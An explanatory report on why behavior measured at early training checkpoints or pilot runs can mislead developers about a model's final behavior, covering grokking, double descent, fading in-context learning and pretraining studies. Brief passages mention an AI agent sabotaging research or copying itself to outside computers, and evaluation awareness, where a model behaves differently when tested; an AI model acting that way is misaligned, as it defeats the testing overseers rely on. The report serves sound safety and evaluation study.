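# Why early-checkpoint behavior may fail to predict a model's behavior after extended training

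## What do developers infer from an early checkpoint or a pilot run?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. Training the biggest models takes months, and developers save copies of the parameters along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. A checkpoint can be loaded and used like a finished model, so developers test checkpoints and draw conclusions about the model that training will eventually produce. Before the main run, they do something similar with a pilot run, which is a shorter or smaller trial. Both practices assume that the model will continue to behave much as it did early on. This is often true, but sometimes the model changes late in training, or in a way the early tests gave no hint of, and a conclusion drawn from a correctly run test turns out to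 be wrong.

### Training and loss

Training goes in steps. At each step the training program feeds the model a batch of text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the program nudges the parameters so that the tokens that really did come next would have received slightly more. The quantity that all this nudging reduces is the loss. For a language model it is the average error in predicting the next token:

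$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, $x_i$ for the i-th token in a text of N tokens, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gave that token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Developers track the loss on the training text and on held-out text, which they don't train on, because a model can lower its training loss by memorizing. Some sources call this loss log-perplexity.

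On a chart the loss drops steeply at first and then flattens. A stretch in which it hardly changes is a loss plateau, and it is natural to take one as a sign that the model has settled. But the loss is an average over everything the model reads. Suppose some skill matters for one token in ten thousand, and the model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 1% to giving them 99%. For that skill, this is the difference between hopeless and nearly perfect. The loss falls by less than 0.0005, which nobody would notice on the chart. (In some small experiments, models have jumped from memorizing their examples to solving new ones long after they fitted the training data perfectly, an effect that researchers call grokking.)

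Developers first pretrain a model to predict text. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of longer and more carefully chosen material (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Post-training follows, and it includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations of good answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, for instance in a software sandbox or with a simulated user, a program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behavior more likely. The order and number of rounds vary by developer. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints from every stage across the six models in the K2-Horizon family.

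### Why developers test before the end

Developers use pilot runs to find problems before committing to a full pretraining run. *No Second Run* (2026), by a team at SII and Xinxu AI, reports that a full run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialized chip running for an hour) and that most projects can afford only one. Before its own run of 11.8 trillion tokens, the team made two pilot runs, stopping them at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The pilots revealed defects in the data that no one had spotted. When asked for a dinner recommendation, one pilot model instead wrote and solved a multiple-choice quiz about whether a sentence made sense. The developers traced the habit to a batch of synthetic questions and filtered it more strictly. At the 1-trillion-token mark, the average score on 22 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, was 47.78 in the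 first pilot, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. Because data and settings changed together, these gains can't be attributed to any single repair.

Developers also need to choose between recipes, meaning the mix of data, the model's design and the training settings. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, has a rule it calls derisking, which is to change nothing until a test has shown that the change helps. The trials should be quick, so that a team can run many, and should show differences between recipes early on. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that some promising small trials did not carry over to full size, and that the team restarted a training run after 1 trillion tokens.

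Companies long treated a model's release as the deadline for safety testing. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argues that this is too late. Thieves can steal the parameters of an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers during internal use or even during training. METR therefore wanted developers to test models before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast what their next models would be able to do. OpenAI has since moved toward this position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,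 by the blogger thezvi, reports that in November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose access can include training checkpoints. Because such tests happen at intervals, developers have to rely on the latest result to judge training that has not happened yet.

### From step t to step T

Let $\theta_t$ be a model's parameters after t steps of training, and let $b(\theta)$ be the behavior of interest, such as the share of coding problems the model solves or the share of conversations in which it deceives the user. A developer measures $b(\theta_t)$ and uses it to make a claim about $b(\theta_T)$, where T is the last step. A safety decision requires only that $b(\theta_T)$ stay below some limit, and a choice between two recipes requires only that the one ahead at step t still be ahead at step T. Both claims assume that the remaining training will not change b enough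 to make them false, and the test at step t cannot establish this.

Developers extrapolate in time when they use an early checkpoint to predict a model's behavior later in the same run, and in scale when they use a completed small run, with fewer parameters or tokens, to predict a large one. To choose a data mix, *K2-Horizon* trained 33 small models for each candidate, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted curves to the results. It used the curves to predict results for models of up to 31.2 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, about 20 times the largest model and 340 times the largest token count in the fit. *No Second Run* used its pilots "to surface and eliminate problems, not to extrapolate scores". It argues that small differences at trial size can grow large at trillions of tokens, and that extrapolating from a series of increasingly large trials assumes that only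 size changes.

An early checkpoint can perform worse than a completed pilot run trained on the same number of tokens, though the two are easy to confuse. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) took checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run and compared them with models whose whole training had lasted 20 or 40 billion. After the same brief fine-tuning, the complete 40-billion-token model solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark at least once in sixteen tries, while the checkpoint from the longer run solved 9.4%. The learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, partly explains the difference. Developers usually reduce it toward the end of a run so that the parameters can settle, and a checkpoint from the middle is saved before that happens.

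The score measured at step t may also be inaccurate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, calculates that on a test of 36 questions, accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. Its developers had been choosing checkpoints with a test of that size. When they increased it to 500 questions, their peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points, and the gaps between neighboring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. The version they had ranked best still ranked best.

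### Four ways to be wrong

Even a good measurement of an early checkpoint can mislead developers, because a behavior that is absent early in training may appear later. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues gave small models reinforcement learning on anything from 0 to 400,000 mathematics examples. Accuracy rose until about 150,000 to 200,000 examples, roughly leveled off, and then collapsed at 350,000 and 400,000. In the last steps, the models had learned to write much longer answers, which often exceeded the amount of text they could handle at once. A developer who ran a pilot of 250,000 examples would have seen accuracy that seemed to have leveled off for good.

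Developers can also miss new abilities because no one has written a test for them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects more surprises as the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

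A behavior that passed an early test can also disappear with further training. Qi and colleagues took a model trained on 160 billion tokens of educational web text and continued its pretraining on mathematical text alone, up to 50 billion tokens. The more mathematics it trained on, the worse it did on general questions of common sense and elementary science, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing 8 billion tokens of the old material back in kept the scores higher, so the loss was avoidable, but only for a developer who knew to look for it after the general test had gone well.

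The ranking of two recipes can change with more training or a larger model. In the same study, models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters were each pretrained on 80 billion tokens and then given identical further training. The smaller model scored slightly higher on mathematics, 14.1% to 13.2%, by majority vote over sixteen answers. With 160 billion tokens of pretraining, the smaller model scored 14.2% and the larger one 26.4%, so a comparison at 80 billion tokens would have favored the wrong size for the longer run. The K2 Team faced a similar choice between data mixes. In its trials with 1.5 billion parameters, a mix rich in question-and-answer material averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, against 36.6 for a mix heavy in web text, and led at every checkpoint the team evaluated. But the team's fitted curves predicted that the question-and-answer mix would come last at 31.2 billion parameters,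 with 55.1 against 57.4 for the web-heavy mix, so the team chose the latter. This shows that the team took the risk of a reversal seriously, but the reversal was only a forecast and does not prove that the team chose correctly.

Finally, the test may measure something different later in training. The simplest case is when benchmark questions leak into the web data that models train on. The K2 Team removed 88,625 documents that overlapped with benchmark questions, but acknowledged that its method would miss paraphrased or translated questions. If such documents remain in the data, a later checkpoint may remember answers that an early one had to work out, so their scores may not measure the same ability.

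A test can also miss changes in a model. In the main run of *No Second Run*, the average benchmark score of the raw checkpoints stayed near 61 between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, as if training had stalled. When the developers gave each checkpoint the same short course of fine-tuning and tested it on a different set of benchmarks, the average rose from 65.34 to 66.83 over that stretch. The gain is small, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning with other random seeds, but a later stretch of the run shows the same pattern with a larger rise. For safety tests, the worrying version of this problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently than it would elsewhere. Pachocki expects this recognition to grow.

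### Capability and propensity

So far, "behavior" has covered both capability and propensity, which can differ. Capability is what a model can do when a tester pushes it, with many attempts, careful instructions or a little extra training. Propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but rarely tell one.

What a model can do and what it usually does may change at different times because different stages of training affect them. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, but a raw pretrained model mainly continues text and has no settled manner toward a user, as the dinner question showed. Post-training supplies that manner, and it can do so without adding much to what the model could already do. Qi and colleagues found a case in which a model's usual answers improved while the range of problems it could solve shrank. They ran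 reinforcement learning repeatedly over the same 100,000 examples. The accuracy of the model's single most likely answer rose until somewhere between 8 and 16 passes and then held steady, but the share of problems it solved at least once in sixteen attempts fell markedly after 4 passes. The models were small and sixteen attempts is a weak test of what a model can do, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems.

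In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on one fixed set of held-out data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster. It differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the methods applied after pretraining as mostly harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates. If both are right, the pretrained models of 2023 had a good deal of capability that nobody had yet drawn out. But reinforcement learning may instead have taught the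 models new skills, and the loss figures do not show which happened.

In practice, developers can fine-tune a pretrained checkpoint briefly before judging it. The developers in *No Second Run* did this with 23 checkpoints, and the ranking changed. In one group of 13, the checkpoint ranked first on raw scores fell to third, and the sixth rose to first. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar protocol of short, fixed fine-tuning runs, which its developers adopted because raw scores did not correlate reliably with results after post-training. Brief fine-tuning helps developers judge capability but is much less useful for judging propensity, since a short standard course gives the checkpoint behavioral tendencies that may differ from those the full post-training will produce.

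## Can a model change long after its loss has stopped falling?

A model can change long after its loss has stopped falling, at least in small experiments that researchers can run for far longer than seems useful. In the best-known example, *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic. They found that a network could memorize its training examples almost at once, fail on new ones for about a hundred thousand steps, and then learn the rule behind them.

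### Division modulo 97

Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, so 96 + 2 = 1. Similarly, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. Since nothing can be divided by zero, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 division problems. The experimenters trained a small transformer, the design that language models use, on a random half of them and held back the rest. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. It had to work out from the equations how the symbols relate, which the paper compares to solving a Sudoku.

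The network fitted its training equations almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. On held-out equations, it did little better than guessing (about 1 in 97 correct) until roughly step 100,000. Its accuracy then climbed, coming close to perfect near step 1,000,000. The held-out loss rose from step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. At the paper's usual batch size of 512 equations, 1,000,000 steps is about 110,000 passes through the training set.

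### Stopping at step 10,000

By step 10,000 of this run, training accuracy has been nearly perfect for 9,000 steps, and the training loss has plateaued, with almost no room left to fall. A developer who saves a checkpoint at that point and has to report what the model can do can't tell from training accuracy whether it has learned to divide or has only memorized 4,656 answers. Accuracy would be nearly perfect in either case.

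Held-out accuracy at this checkpoint is close to chance, which is a very poor forecast of the accuracy the model will reach with more training. The held-out loss is higher than it was at step 100 and still rising. This pattern is usually called overfitting, which means that the network is fitting the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of new ones. The usual remedy is early stopping, in which the developer halts the run and goes back to the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. Here, early stopping would end a run that was on course to solve the task completely.

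Testing more checkpoints wouldn't help, because the developer would see the same poor accuracy and a worsening loss at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. Any sensible extrapolation from those results would predict failure. A second run on a larger share of the equations would be more useful, because Power and colleagues found that training and held-out results improve nearly together with more data. The developer would then know that this kind of network can learn division, but not when this particular run would.

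Some runs that look like this one don't improve later, at least not in the time allowed. Power and colleagues also trained networks on a more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. These networks memorized their examples but never solved new ones, even when trained on 95% of the equations. At step 10,000, such a run and the division run would look much the same on all four measures. The experimenters ended the failed runs at 100,000 steps, about when the division run had begun to improve, though the comparison isn't exact because the division run used a slower setting. Nobody knows whether the failed runs would have improved with more training.

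The developer could also look inside the network. Power and colleagues plotted the output layer of a network that had learned modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a circle, as on a clock face. But they did this with networks that could already solve new problems. Researchers have since looked for internal signs that a jump is coming.

### What sets the length of the delay

The amount of training data has the most effect on how long this delayed change takes. Power and colleagues trained models on part of a table of 14,400 equations, each giving the result of one reshuffling of five objects followed by another. When the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to solve new equations by 40 to 50%. The time to fit the training equations barely changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

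*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits one formula to 297 runs that grokked, and finds that doubling the share of data used for training cuts the time to grokking by a factor of about 4.1. By that formula, going from 26% of the data to 25% should add only about 8% to the delay. Differences in set-up may explain the mismatch, but a single curve fitted over a wide range will also smooth out a steep rise near the smallest workable data set, and this fit leaves out every run that did not grok. A developer who used the formula to decide how long to wait would make the largest errors when the delay is longest.

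Weight decay also has a large effect. It shrinks every parameter a little toward zero at each step, which favors solutions that don't need large parameters. Power and colleagues found that, compared with most other adjustments they tried, it more than halved the data a network needed to learn the rule within 100,000 steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight weight decay strengths, again on arithmetic modulo 97.

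| Weight decay | Runs that grokked, out of 10 | Average steps to grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | none |
| 0.01 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 | about 43,700 |
| 5.0 | 0 | none |

At the strong end, the weight decay penalty is so heavy that it interferes with learning. The zeros at the weak end are harder to interpret, but those runs probably needed more training. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) describes similar experiments on models of three sizes, from about 12,000 to 50 million parameters. With a weight decay of 0.01, 10 of 12 runs grokked at the smallest size, 8 of 12 at the middle size and 1 of 12 at the largest, while at 0.1 and 0.3 every run did. The paper suggests that its limit of 15,000 passes through the data may have ended the slow runs too early. At a weight decay of 0.01, a developer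 who expected the largest model to grok on the same schedule as the smallest would have been wrong in 11 of 12 runs.

Grokking can occur without weight decay. Power and colleagues switched it off in the division run to emphasize how late the change can come. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. It finds that weight decay affects how long the delay lasts and how accurate the model can get, but not whether grokking occurs.

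The third condition is the size of the parameters before training starts. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plot loss against the overall size of the parameters. The training loss is L-shaped, high for very small parameters and low for everything larger, while the held-out loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large parameters soon reaches its lowest training loss, but its parameters still have to drift a long way to reach the range where held-out loss is low. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and got rid of it on arithmetic. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) notes that a mathematical proof later confirmed that larger starting parameters and weaker weight decay both lengthen the delay. In its own experiments, similar delays occurred with other penalties in place of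 weight decay.

### Why the parameters keep moving

A model with two parameters shows how this works. Let it predict $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and let the true rule be $y = x_1$, so the second input is irrelevant. Suppose $x_2$ is zero in every training example. Training will push $w_1$ to 1, but $w_2$ has no effect on the training loss, so a model with $w_2 = 8$ fits the examples exactly as well as one with $w_2 = 0$. On new data where $x_2$ varies, the model with $w_2 = 8$ makes large errors, while the other still predicts perfectly.

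The gradient is the signal that tells the training program which way to nudge each parameter, and for $w_2$ it is zero throughout. Weight decay still acts on it, though. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the value after k steps is

$$w_2(k) = (1-\eta\lambda)^k\, w_2(0) \approx e^{-\eta\lambda k}\, w_2(0)$$

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, $w_2$ halves about every 700 steps. Starting from 8, it takes about 4,400 steps to drop below 0.1. The training loss is flat for nearly all of that time, while the error on new data falls by a factor of several thousand. Starting from 4, the drop takes about 3,700 steps. With a tenth of the weight decay, the drop from 8 takes 44,000 steps, and with no weight decay $w_2$ never changes. (Weight decay also holds $w_1$ slightly below 1, by too little to matter.)

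Irrelevant inputs have the same effect in experiments. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, induced grokking on arithmetic-style data by adding inputs that carried spurious information, and also found it in linear regression, which isn't a neural network. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, proves a general version of the two-parameter argument for linear models. The parameters can move in some directions without changing any training prediction, and only weight decay moves them in those directions. The delay is then roughly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where β is the share of each step's movement that carries over into the next. The argument is only approximate for real networks, but Kim reports that the delay in a modular addition experiment followed the predicted scaling.

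The weight-decay sweep in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* partially tests the same idea. The paper multiplies each delay by the weight decay and corrects for how far the parameters had to shrink. If shrinkage were the whole explanation, the result would be the same at every weight decay. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the result fell from 625 to 434, while the uncorrected time to grokking fell sixfold. So shrinkage accounts for most of the delay in that range, but not all of it.

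The division run can't have worked this way, since it had no weight decay. One likely reason the model kept changing is that the loss of a model that outputs probabilities never quite reaches zero, because the model can always become a little more certain of the right answer. The remaining gradients are tiny, but Adam, the optimizer used in that run, divides each gradient by its recent size before updating the parameter, so small gradients can still cause ordinary-sized steps. The random choice of examples in each batch also adds noise. Power and colleagues found that such noise helped networks solve new problems, but they did not establish what caused the model in the division run to go from memorizing to dividing.

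A network with 400,000 parameters can fit all 4,656 of its training equations in many different ways. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the problem as a sum of errors. One part is the error on the training examples, and another measures how much the network's output varies between nearby inputs. The second part, which the training loss does not include, can stay large after the first has almost vanished, and it needs extra time to shrink. If the two shrink together, generalization is not delayed. Grokking is the worst case, where the second lags far behind. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* also warns that similar learning curves can come from quite different processes.

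### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

The hump in the held-out loss of the division run had a precedent. *Deep Double Descent*, by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), showed that a model's performance on new data can get worse and then better again as the model gets bigger. The same can happen to a model of fixed size as it trains for longer. Its error on new data falls, rises as the model overfits, and then falls a second time. OpenAI's summary of the work, *deep double descent*, describes this as a regime in which training longer reverses overfitting. The effect is stronger when the experimenters deliberately mislabel some of the training examples.

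In epochwise double descent, a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again during training. One explanation uses effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) describes the hypothesis that this number grows with training time. Early on, the model can't fit everything and learns mostly broad patterns. Its error on new data peaks when it can only just fit the whole training set, including wrong labels, because it needs a contorted function to do so. With further training, the model has many ways to fit the data and can find less contorted ones. This explanation remains a conjecture. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) likewise attributes the effect to an interaction between training dynamics and noise in the data.

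Model size affects whether test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 20% of the labels wrong and up to 4,000 passes through the data. Only networks above a certain width showed this pattern. Narrower ones couldn't fit the training set, and their test error did not come down within the 4,000 passes. A pilot run with a narrow network would therefore not have shown how a wide one behaves.

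*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions whether double descent matters much in practice, partly because it isn't expected to appear when developers use early stopping. Early stopping does avoid the rise between the two low points, but a developer who stops at the first never learns whether the second would have been lower, and in the division run the second was better.

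### An ability that fades while the loss still falls

In grokking, a general solution replaces a narrow one, but the reverse can also happen. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a task that a transformer could solve either by in-context learning or from memory. Each training sequence had eight labeled images of handwritten characters, then a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from a match. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorize the labels of all 1,600 characters.

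Singh and colleagues tested which method a model was using by giving it sequences in which two characters had the labels 0 and 1, assigned at random each time. Memorized labels don't help on this test, and guessing gets half the answers right. Accuracy rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with identical settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, so its results gave no sign that the ability would fade. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps.

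They then looked for ways to prevent the fading. Making the network deeper did not stop it, but using more characters, a wider network, or a mix of common and rare characters slowed or postponed it. L2 regularization, which is closely related to weight decay, seemed to remove the fading for as long as they trained. But the model then memorized few or no labels, and the fading came back when the penalty was too strong.

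Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the loss of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer to see what replaced it. Their test prompts swapped the labels of two familiar characters, so a model relying on the prompt would give the swapped label and one relying on memory would give the old one. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network relied on both, shifting steadily toward memory. It ended with a hybrid method, recalling the label from training but needing to find it somewhere in the prompt before it could answer.

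Most of the network hardly changed during this switch. Earlier checkpoints behaved much as before when the experimenters gave them the second layer from the end of training, except at the very start of training. The change was in the first layer, whose attention heads (the parts that choose which tokens to draw information from) stopped attending to the previous token and attended to the current token instead. The experimenters also preserved in-context learning by making the image in the question identical to one in the prompt.

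Both methods give the right answer on sequences like those in training. A developer who tested each checkpoint on such sequences would have seen excellent scores throughout, and would have needed a test where the two methods give different answers to see that the model had switched from one to the other.

### Collapse after grokking

A network may keep changing after it has grokked. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with starting parameters eight times the usual size and no weight decay. Accuracy on new images rose sharply after about 100,000 steps and peaked near 1 million, as in other grokking experiments. By 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the images, it had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy was still perfect. A developer who stopped at 1 million steps would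 have had good reason to think the network had finished changing.

With a weight decay of 0.01, the network's performance dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed close to it for a long time. So the collapse depends heavily on the lack of weight decay, and few developers would train without it. Prakash and Martin found patterns shaped like particular digits in the collapsed network's first layer and read them as a sign that the network had begun to memorize individual prototypes.

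Their follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), also tested a smaller starting size. With parameters four times the usual size, the climb began at about 50,000 steps and the decline at about 500,000, both after roughly half as many steps as with parameters eight times the usual size. Prakash and Martin also found a collapse in a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where average accuracy on new problems fell from 97% to 68%. The abstract's claim that accuracy fell "back to chance" is an overstatement. Chance is 10% for digits and less than 1% for addition modulo 113, so the networks lost much of what they had learned but also kept a good deal of it. Both experiments are very small, and other groups would need to repeat them to establish how common the collapse is.

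### Small data and many passes

All these experiments trained networks on small datasets of a few thousand equations, 1,000 digits or some tens of thousands of images, and repeated the data thousands or even millions of times. Small datasets are easy to memorize, and the repetition gives the network plenty of time to change afterward. Language models train mostly on fresh text, which leaves less room for a long gap between fitting the examples and learning the rule. Power and colleagues found that the gap shrank when they added data to their experiments.

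Many grokking experiments use strong regularization, but the division run used none, and networks without it have also lost in-context learning or collapsed. Within limits, more weight decay makes grokking happen sooner, and regularization helps prevent both the loss of in-context learning and collapse. A pilot run could mislead a developer about a main run that uses a different strength of weight decay, and the direction of the error would depend on which of these effects was involved.

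The experimenters also chose settings that would make the effects easy to see. Power and colleagues trained the division run for ten times their usual number of steps, and Prakash and Martin multiplied the starting parameters by eight. These runs show that late changes are possible, but not how often they happen in runs that weren't designed to produce them.

None of these teams trained a full language model to look for late changes. Singh and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they replaced the character images with token representations from Meta's LLaMa models. In-context learning faded there too, and sooner, but the task was still to label items from a short list of examples. Ordinary language has a huge number of distinct items, most of them rare, and in their experiments both properties slowed or postponed the fading. They suggested this might be why nobody had yet documented the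 fading in large language models.

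## Do such late changes occur when large language models are pretrained?

Language models change in similar ways during pretraining, but the documented changes are smaller than the jump in the division run, and most come early, while the loss is still falling. The best-documented late change appears only after fine-tuning, not in the pretrained model's own test scores. Researchers have also had to redefine what they are looking for, because a language model is trained on most of its text only once.

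### Grokking when the model reads each text once

The training program computes the loss on each batch before it updates the parameters, so the training loss on text that appears only once is already close to a test on unseen text. The gap between training and held-out results that defines grokking therefore hardly appears. The division network was also trained and tested on the same task, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token and then tested on mathematics or grammar. A researcher who claims that a language model "fitted its examples first and generalized later" has to decide which parts of the training text count as the examples.

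Two groups have looked for delayed generalization in pretraining. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, track the model's loss on individual training passages. They count a passage as memorized once its loss is low and stable, and generalization as delayed if scores on related benchmarks start to climb only later. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, sort test questions by whether the key phrase in each one occurs in the training text, and measure how much longer the model takes to master the questions whose phrases it hasn't seen.

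### Memorized passages in OLMoE

Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each of its layers contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues examined 10 evenly spaced checkpoints from its pretraining on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. For each subject, they used 10,000 passages from OLMoE's training data and 10,000 benchmark questions.

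They computed the loss ℓ of every passage at every checkpoint. A passage counts as memorized from a given step if, at every checkpoint t from then on,

$$\ell(\theta_t)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\ell(\theta_t)-\ell(\theta_T)|\le\delta$$

where $\theta_T$ is the final model. They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each subject so that 20 to 25% of the passages qualified before the last checkpoint. Before testing a checkpoint on benchmark questions, they fine-tuned it lightly, with three passes through a set of instructions or worked problems, so that it could follow a question. A question counted as learned from the point after which the model got it right at nearly every checkpoint. They then paired groups of passages with groups of questions on similar topics.

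Passages settled at different steps, and benchmark scores in a subject began to rise steadily only after a good number of its passages had settled. This took many more passages in mathematics and code than in common sense and chemistry. In the mathematics pairs that Li and colleagues plot, scores jump after the loss on the matching passages has leveled off, and the delay is longer for passages that settled later. They call this local grokking because it happens at different times for different groups of data, with no single moment when the whole model improves.

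Li and colleagues also recorded the sequence of experts that each passage used and counted the edits needed to turn one passage's sequence into another's. Within a subject, this distance kept shrinking after the loss on the passages had settled, which suggests the model was handling related passages in increasingly similar ways. Between mathematics and code passages, it showed no trend. In the four subjects, the distance's correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98, while the correlation for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. They propose using the distance to monitor generalization during pretraining, since it takes almost no extra computation.

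The definition of "memorized" is looser than the word's usual meaning. For the chemistry passages, Li and colleagues tried values of ε from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%. A model that had memorized a passage in the usual sense would be near 100%. The definition also compares each checkpoint with the final model, so nobody can apply it during training. The monitor, as tested, has the same problem because they computed it on passages chosen with that definition.

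Li and colleagues computed the correlations from fewer than ten checkpoints per subject, because they left out those from before accuracy began its sustained rise. With so few points, any two quantities that drift steadily in one direction will correlate strongly, even if they are barely related. Muckatira and colleagues also object that the fine-tuning before each test makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern.

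Li and colleagues also concentrated on the passages whose loss settled earliest, since those leave the most checkpoints to study afterward. Passages chosen for settling early will tend to have partners that settle later, even if the two are unrelated. The study does show that OLMoE's benchmark scores kept improving after its loss on a fifth to a quarter of the sampled passages had stopped changing. But that is much less surprising than the division run, because the model could still learn from the rest.

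### Grammar in the first 2,000 steps

Muckatira and colleagues tested their models without any fine-tuning. They trained small models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on C4, a collection of English web text, for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested each checkpoint on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing gets about half the pairs right.

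For each pair, they extracted a critical phrase, the shortest stretch that contains the error and the context needed to notice it. In "Paula reference Robert", the phrase is "Paula reference". They counted a pair as exposed if either the correct or the incorrect version of its phrase occurred word for word in the C4 text of those 2,000 steps, and as unexposed otherwise. The delay is how many steps later the model reached 80% accuracy on the unexposed pairs than on the exposed pairs. The table gives the results for the 60-million-parameter model, which they trained three times.

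| Point of grammar | Example of a pair | Delay in steps | Runs with a significant delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 100 to 500 | 2 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, changed verb | Paula references / Paula reference | 300 to 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, changed noun | the students perform / the student perform | 300 to 900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participle | the mushroom went bad / gone bad | 500 to 600 | 3 of 3 |
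| Sentences with "there" | there is soon to be / there is willing to be | 400 to 500 | 3 of 3 |

To test whether a delay was significant, they shuffled the pairs 1,000 times into two random groups of the same sizes and checked how often the shuffled groups produced a delay as long. This rules out group size as the cause, but not word frequency. A phrase that occurs verbatim in 200 million tokens probably consists of common words, which the model might learn sooner anyway.

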